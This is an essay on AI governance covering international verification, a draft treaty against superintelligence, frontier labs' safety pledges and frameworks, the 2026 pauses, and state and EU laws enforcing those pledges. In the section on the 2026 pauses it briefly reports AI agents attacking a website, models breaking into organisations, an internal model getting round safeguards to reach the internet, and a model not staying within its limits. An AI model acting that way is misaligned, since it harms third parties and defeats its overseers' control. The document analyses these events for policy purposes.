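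| What inspectors would check | How | What is not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Factory and customs records, satellite images, electricity use, site visits | Tracing chips already sold or smuggled; finding small sites |
| How much computing a training run used | Sealed chip records, network monitors, repeated samples | Devices that can withstand tampering by a state |
| What a model can do | Joint tests in a secure facility | Tests that reliably rule out a dangerous ability |
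| Whether forbidden research is under way | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Protection for informants in closed states |
| Whether a human took a military decision | Records of orders, interviews after an incident | Nearly everything |

Baker and colleagues stress that many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested against serious attack, and that a monitoring system of this size would need its own safeguards against abuse. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025) are also hopeful about checking large-scale AI work, if governments invest in the means to do it.

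Trump and Xi chose the last row of the table, human control over weapons. This is harder to inspect than a training run, which needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The difference between a weapon that waits for a human and one that doesn't may be a line of software that an engineer can change in an afternoon, and no general will show a rival the inside of his command system to prove that a human is in control. Because inspection can't easily support an understanding about human control, it has to rely on the two sides' shared fear of accidents, and perhaps on investigation after something has gone wrong.

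### A draft with every blank filled in

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a possible complete agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to declare runs above 10²² operations and accept monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be registered and kept at a monitored site. The coalition would also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

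The figure of 16 chips is low enough that an unregistered group could do little harm within any reasonable period. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would need about a month.

But if better methods keep halving the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, within two years the same sixteen chips could do in about seven months what would once have taken them five years. So the draft has to restrict research as well as hardware. Restricting research causes much of the difficulty, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, and many scientists would find a ban on publishing or pursuing certain kinds of mathematics intolerable even if they accepted the reason for it.

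The draft is just as explicit about penalties. Members would normally start with measures such as trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or destroy the hardware of a project that refused to stop, whether or not its government had joined. This threat might be believable against a small country. If the offender were the United States or China, it would be much like MAIM's threat and raise the same doubts about whether anyone would carry it out. The draft's main advantage over MAIM is that it gives both countries a measurable line and years of inspections before they reach that point.

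A limit of 10²⁴ is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly twenty times the limit. Companies could keep selling their existing models, but they couldn't train new ones as large as those that now earn their money. MIRI's researchers accept this because they think the alternative may be human extinction. They also admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. President Trump, who called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, would have to change his view considerably before signing one.

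MIRI's draft is about as deep, in the sense used by Downs and his colleagues, as an agreement can get, and its enforcement is correspondingly heavy. A critic might point out that it has no depth at all today, because nobody will sign it. But it still shows how much enforcement governments would need if by "humans must remain in control" they meant that nobody may build superintelligence.

### Do vague pledges harden?

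People who defend a vague pledge often call it a first step. The best example they have is the ozone layer.

In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to study damage to the ozone layer and take "appropriate measures" without setting a limit on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, the Montreal Protocol set dates for halving the use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals responsible. It also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to join. In 1990, the members agreed to phase out these chemicals and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

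The protocol also held up after a later breach, which scientists detected by sampling the air, without needing access to any factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public.

Ozone had several advantages, however. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals, and some of them expected to profit from selling substitutes. The damage was measurable and frightened people in rich countries. *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (Downs, Danish and Barsoom, 2000) doubts that such cases are typical. It finds little evidence across environmental agreements that starting with a broad, shallow agreement tends to produce a deep one.

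The Biological Weapons Convention contained a clear ban but no means of checking compliance. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add one, which would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biological defence programmes. The talks collapsed, and half a century after the treaty came into force, it still had no inspectorate.

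AI has something in common with both CFCs and biological weapons. Like CFCs, the most advanced chips come from very few factories, and large data centres are hard to hide, so governments could tighten a limit on training over time, much as they did the ozone rules, if they came to want it. They would need a stronger reason than they had in 1987, because no one sells a harmless substitute for a more capable AI system. The Shenzhen understanding looks more like the ban on biological weapons, because what it forbids would take place inside secret facilities, and checking compliance would mean opening those facilities to a rival.

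## Companies' pledges about their own models: what was promised, kept and changed

An AI company can limit its own models without waiting for a treaty and learn what they can do without inspectors, but everyone else has to trust what it reports. The leading developers have been pledging such limits since 2023. Outsiders can now see that they kept some pledges and rewrote others, and what they did when keeping one became difficult.

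### If a model can do this, the company must do that

Most of these pledges follow a pattern that Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), calls an "if-then commitment": if a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay releasing or developing the model until it does. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023.

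In his main example, the capability is advising an amateur well enough that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A company whose model could do this would release it only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from the released version. It would store the model only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. If the company couldn't do both, it shouldn't release or keep the model.

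This kind of pledge appeals both to people who expect such a model next year and to people who never expect one, because the second group thinks the pledge will require little more than some testing. But this also makes the pledge fragile. A company promises while the capability looks distant and must follow through once it arrives, when rivals may be only weeks behind. The Alliance had the same problem with its threat against the Empire.

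Testing for the capability is difficult too, because nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon. Karnofsky lists some substitutes, such as having amateurs attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, or having a human expert play the AI in an online chat to show which steps people most need help with. Most companies used simpler tests, such as biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these is probably not dangerous, but a good score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

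In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own results, and the commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

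The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Four more companies had signed by then, and METR counted twelve published frameworks at the end of that year. Elon Musk's xAI brought a draft to Paris that covered only future models. It set itself a deadline of three months to finish the document but took about six.

Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google had labelled the March version experimental, so the dispute was partly about whether making an experimental model publicly available counts as deploying it.

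### From a test result to a decision

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking what its models can do to safeguards or to a halt. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and the 2025 version works roughly like this:

1. Staff run quick automated tests on a new model, and slower, more searching ones if the results are worrying.
2. They compare the results with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.
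3. If the model has reached High, they describe the safeguards that would make it safe enough to release. If it has reached Critical, the safeguards must also cover development, and work halts until the company has decided what those safeguards should be.
4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation.
5. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

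Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the decision to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an officer responsible for the policy. At both companies, staff who think a model is too dangerous have to persuade someone who is also accountable for revenue.

Small differences in wording can change what a pledge requires. According to Karnofsky, the early OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks matched particular safeguards to particular levels of danger, whereas Google DeepMind chose its safeguards case by case. Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a threshold too soon, it would put further work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as better warning tests. It could therefore have kept that promise by adding a test and continuing the work.

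Companies have sometimes followed their frameworks when it was inconvenient. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons. However, about a week earlier it had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protecting a model against the company's most sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, but Anthropic can't expect much credit for meeting a standard it had just relaxed.

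GPT-6 Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's framework. In September 2026, two days after classing the model as Critical in cybersecurity, the company began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers got the full abilities. This is consistent with an if-then commitment, which allows a dangerous model once the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged the safeguards, and was rewriting the policy at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

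### Exit clauses for when a rival goes ahead

Both companies anticipated that a competitor might be less careful. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

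This is a fairly good exit clause. It gives outsiders some notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does when a state wants to leave, and it limits how far standards can fall. But the limit depends on the least careful company. Suppose safeguards could be rated from 0 to 100, OpenAI's were at 80, and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 40. OpenAI could drop to 45 and still be more protective than the rival. If every other company had the same clause, they could all end up just above 40.

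In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. By 2024 the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic would now pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It would instead publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the most careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety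 research.

Competition makes it hard for an AI company to slow down alone. Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slowed down, but none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, supported the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky has a point, since a specific promise written in 2023 could easily require the wrong safeguard in 2026. But an aspirational goal is very hard to break, so it gives outsiders little to rely on.

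Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic broke its promises and how much it had benefited from people who acted on them. That seems to be the strongest complaint. Anthropic could have made the same argument about careless rivals in 2023, when it made the pledge. Since then, the main change was that dangerous models had come closer, so Anthropic would have to give up more to pause. An employee who joined because of the pledge, or a legislator who thought it made a law less urgent, had relied on something Anthropic could withdraw by publishing a new version.

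Withdrawing the pledge seems to have done Anthropic little harm. In November 2026 the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market flotation in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Investors may have preferred the new policy, but staff are more likely to mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, a company that breaks its word about safety may lose staff.

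### Scoring whether companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, is the most systematic check of whether companies kept their pledges. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies had signed up to eight commitments, including testing models before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run a copy). The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

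OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The eleven companies that scored zero may still have guarded their weights well, because a company that never described its security would score zero however good that security was. The study is therefore better evidence of whether outsiders could detect a broken promise than of whether companies broke one. It roughly measures *L* from the earlier illustration, the chance that an audience finds out about a breach and agrees that it was one. For weight security, where a detailed public account might help a thief, *L* was close to zero.

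The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades for safety more generally. In the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got a D or lower. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The institute campaigns for strict limits, so readers may suspect that the grades are harsh, but the ranking should be more reliable because the same experts graded every company.

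A precise pledge doesn't help much if outsiders can't check it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. The public learned of the shortfall only from former insiders, who told *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to that share.

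### The pauses of 2026

Stopping work is better evidence of a company's commitment than a written pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work several times in 2026, but we can't infer their reasons from the pauses alone. A company might stop to show that it is willing to make a sacrifice, or because something has gone so badly wrong that it has little choice. Even a reckless company would stop if its agents were attacking other people's computers, so a pause of that kind is weak evidence of how the company will behave when nobody is watching.

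| Delay | What had happened first | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two weeks without some training of its latest models; its largest planned run held until 28 August | In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Response |
| Anthropic, August: outside cyber tests halted; riskier training paused for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | Response |
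| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of its most capable models paused | An internal model got round safeguards to reach the internet | Response, later presented as a sacrifice |
| OpenAI, September: planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given | Response to a test |
| Anthropic, November to January: training of its next model delayed by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Probably both |

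*Path to Astra* gives OpenAI's account of the first pause, and Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report about GPT-6.1 Astra. The GPT-6.1 Astra delay is the most encouraging of OpenAI's three. As far as the public knows, nothing had escaped or attacked anyone. The company held back a product because of a test result, as a safety framework is supposed to make it do.

The September pause is harder to judge. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI said it had paused "to undertake safety and security work, at a real competitive cost", but didn't mention the incident that, according to Business Standard, came first. Someone who read only that statement could take the pause for pure restraint. Even if OpenAI was responding to an accident, the pause probably did put it at a competitive disadvantage, since Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 that same week. OpenAI could presumably have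 fixed the one fault and kept everything else running. To the extent that it did more than the accident required, the pause is also evidence of restraint.

OpenAI also complained more generally that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. A company that pauses without that knowledge can't tell whether it has made the world safer or only let a rival catch up.

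### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. He said the company wanted to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

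According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company said it was using the delay to work on security, alignment and monitoring. It had moved dozens of people to this work from developing capabilities, was moving well over a hundred more, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems. It was also holding back the general release of some new models until it could detect misuse more reliably. The company said it would extend the delay if progress by January was disappointing.

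Even so, the six-week delay to pretraining may have made very little difference to the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) tried to estimate the effect using a model from his group, the AI Futures Project, of how quickly AI could take over AI research. The model's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. According to UA.News, Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it.

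The delay could still be a good signal even if Lifland is right, since that depends on what Anthropic gave up, not on how much safer the delay made anyone. But outsiders can't verify what Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile post on a software developer's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody will see the day the training starts. The post says Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its October filing for the flotation. If so, the delay is easier to believe, since companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, but the announcement looks less like a new sacrifice.

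*‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day the essay came out. The blog puts the morning's rise at about 7% and notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the essay. Still, it is hard to argue that they punished the company. In September, by contrast, AI stocks fell after Amodei first called for a slowdown and other chief executives agreed with him.

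An earlier delay may be more informative. The same blog reports Amodei's claim, made on X in October, that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. The dates again come from Anthropic, but if the claim is accurate, the company gave up more in this delay and got less credit for it. A sacrifice that few people hear about is a poor signal, but it is better evidence of how a company normally behaves.

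### The fourteen-day wait

Amodei also announced a small rule to slow recursive self-improvement. After Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. He called the rule an experiment, and he wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer.

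If a company finishes a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves its researchers without the newest model about 16% of the time. A 90-day wait keeps them one generation behind, because each model becomes available to them just as the company finishes the next. In Lifland's model, the 14-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept it throughout a period of rapid progress. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both figures are uncertain guesses.

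Lifland generously assumed that the legal wait would apply to every improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could improve its models in steps too small to trigger the wait. Researchers may also use a new model for safety work straight away, and the boundary between safety and capability work is unclear. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably counts as both. Anthropic decides how to classify its own work, and it has named nobody to check the logs.

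### What OpenAI offered the same day

A few hours later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their call for evolving limits on superintelligence. They suggested measuring models by perplexity, alongside other tests, and said OpenAI would publish its own figures over time, even though competitors could learn from them. Apart from the reminder about September, this promise was the only part of the post that had a downside for OpenAI.

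Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by real text. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

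A model's perplexity score depends on how the company divides the text. Many models work with pieces of words, and a model that splits every word in two makes twice as many predictions about the same text. If it is exactly as good as a model with a perplexity of 16 per word, its perplexity per piece is 4. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so nobody else can check them. A regulator could fix part of this by making every company use the same text and calculate perplexity per letter, but the measure would still miss the gains from reasoning.

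OpenAI gave one hint about where the first threshold might lie. It thinks the test for passing it should be "monitorability", or how well people can still follow what a model is doing. That is arguably a better test than any perplexity score, since it concerns the danger itself, but OpenAI didn't say how much monitorability would be enough.

### Five questions for the two statements

Anthropic's statement contains both a pledge about its own conduct and a proposal for a law, and they come out very differently.

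| Question | Anthropic's own pledges | Amodei's proposed law | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it forbid? | Pretraining the next model before January; capability research with a new frontier model for 14 days | Passing capability thresholds without better safeguards; using a much stronger model to build successors for 60 to 90 days | Superintelligence too far beyond people; passing thresholds without proven safeguards |
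| Who judges a breach? | Anthropic | Public agencies, licensed testers, evaluators inside the company | Blank |
| What follows? | Blank | The government blocks training or release | Blank |
| Who carries it out? | Blank | A government agency | Blank |
| When may it change? | Anthropic may extend the delay; the wait is an experiment | The agency may lengthen the wait | As confidence in safety and human abilities grow |

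Amodei's proposal is the most specific of the three, although it still lacks thresholds and no legislature has adopted it. OpenAI relies on standards that companies would share, and gives governments no particular role. Amodei thinks only a law can make everyone comply. In the same essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and this warning also applies to his own 14-day rule.

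Each statement also contains one absolute promise. OpenAI says it would forgo superintelligence rather than surrender human control. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Both promises take effect only when the company changes its own mind, though they sound stronger than anything in the table. Outsiders can't show that Anthropic has stopped believing it can build AI safely, so they could never show that it had broken its promise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei doesn't explain why he would notice if he were wrong.

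Lifland rejects Amodei's premise that a pause is undesirable. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years and America's lead is much shorter. On that view, the promise Anthropic is keeping would be inadequate even if everyone could verify it.

### Who gains from a speed limit?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company bending rules to its own advantage. A company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford testers, evaluators and a 90-day wait, but a smaller one trying to catch up would have far less money to cover the same costs. Leading companies might also like a rule that slows everyone down while they are ahead.

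Sacks was writing about state laws, and Anthropic replied that the California law it had supported exempted smaller companies. Amodei's newer proposal would likewise apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This protects most start-ups but not a challenger about to reach the frontier, the kind of competitor a leading company has most reason to fear.

The objection also does little to explain why people with nothing to sell want stricter rules than Amodei does. Lifland supports giving the government power to block training. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, and answered the essay by saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A rule can be good even if it suits the company that proposes it. Self-interest may even help, because a company that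 profits from a rule has a reason to report rivals who break it.

The objection is stronger as a warning about who writes the details. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Tech Trenches cites a draft bill, reported by Politico in October, that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress. The draft would have let the government halt a model only if it persuaded a judge that a disaster was imminent, with losses above $1 billion or over 50 deaths and serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic soon said it would revise the part about the states, and Amodei's essay says that states should be free to go further. But the draft was considerably more lenient toward Anthropic than the essay is.

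Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argues for a law on the grounds that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had backed out of its own pledge to pause.

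## Laws, auditors and courts as enforcers of company pledges

Outsiders can add a judge and a penalty to a pledge that names neither, but usually only if they can tell what the company promised. For example, when a café labels a cake gluten-free, a food inspector can test the cake and a court can fine the owner, even though the label doesn't mention either of them. An inspector couldn't test a promise that the cake was "baked with love".

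Several governments have this power over AI companies, or soon will. One test of their laws is whether they would have made it harder for Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

### California holds companies to their own policies

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company sets capability thresholds and how it protects its model weights. If a company doesn't follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

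Under SB 53, these pledges therefore have a judge, a penalty and an enforcer, but the company decides what to pledge. It has to describe its approach to each subject, but it could do so by promising to weigh the evidence case by case, a promise that would be hard to break. It can also change its framework at any time. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. The version of Anthropic's policy without the pledge to pause took effect about eight weeks after SB 53 did.

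A company can no longer legally ignore a promise while leaving it on its website, though. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework, protects employees who report dangers to the attorney general, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These rules raise *L*, the chance that someone discovers a breach and recognises it as one. The penalty adds much less, because even the smallest company that must publish a framework takes in $1 million roughly every 18 hours.

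Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, exempting false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under the final text, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. The July attack on Hugging Face apparently killed or injured no one. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

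An early dispute shows how loose wording can protect a company. *Fortune* reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The Midas Project couldn't test that answer in court, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law.

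### New York adds a regulator and Illinois an auditor

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical, so a company's framework can be as vague in New York as in California. Hochul was right that companies need to know what the law expects of them, but the amended act mostly lets them decide that themselves.

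New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments to the act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that only the state's attorney general could enforce the original version. The amended version also gives broad enforcement powers to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A new office there can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If its rules define what a threshold or a safeguard must contain, companies will have less freedom to be vague.

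Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can pursue them. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to the software supplier Carahsoft.

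The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. If the company has promised to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, the auditor can look for dated test records, but if the promise is only for "appropriate" testing, the auditor can report little more than that some testing took place. An audit might still embarrass a company whose framework contains nothing to check.

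Developers will also hire their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a similar arrangement on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors hired by the factories tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited then polluted less. An AI auditor with no shares in the developer may still want next year's contract, so Illinois would probably get more honest audits if the state assigned the auditors.

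### Europe relies less on the pledge

Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of the company's own policy. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order access to a model, appoint outside experts to test it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

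A company can't escape these duties by rewriting its framework, though it can dispute whether a risk is systemic or a safeguard is good enough. If the Commission is considering action against a developer, the developer can offer a commitment to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that commitment legally binding. None of the three American laws offers such a direct way to make a voluntary pledge enforceable.

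| Law | Who judges | Largest penalty | Can a company escape by rewriting its pledge or making it vaguer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | Mostly yes, but it must publish and justify the change |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The financial regulator; the original text named the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly yes, unless the regulator's rules prevent it |
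| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | An auditor reports from 2028; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly yes, but an auditor may expose it |
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | The European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Mostly no |

The American laws may not last in their current form. Donald Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

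### When a broken pledge counts as deception

Laws against deceiving customers can also enforce a pledge. Under a test the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary people don't take seriously, such as "the best coffee in the world".

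An English court applied the same distinction in a famous contract case. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the product, caught influenza and claimed the reward. The company called its offer a mere puff, but in 1892 the judges made it pay, partly because of the deposit.

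In 2024 a federal judge in New York let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proceed with a fraud claim against SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached, over a statement on its website about its password rules and access controls. He dismissed the claims about press releases and blog posts in which the company had praised its commitment to security, because he considered that praise puffery. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent.

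A court would probably treat OpenAI's promise to forgo superintelligence rather than surrender human control much like those blog posts. Anthropic's statement that it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems is more like the website, since a court could check whether it is true.

Deception law is better suited to punishing a company for lying about its current practices or intentions than for changing its mind. A company that sincerely promises to pause, and later announces that it won't, hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The law does limit how companies can apply some policy changes. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to information that customers had already provided. AI safety pledges have no obvious equivalent of that information. An engineer who joined Anthropic because of its pledge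 to pause also relied on the old policy, but she is not a customer, and the company holds nothing of hers that it must handle under the old terms.

Customers may also struggle to enforce a pledge in court. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails probably didn't choose it because of its developer's policy on biological weapons, so a court may doubt that a broken promise on the subject mattered to them.

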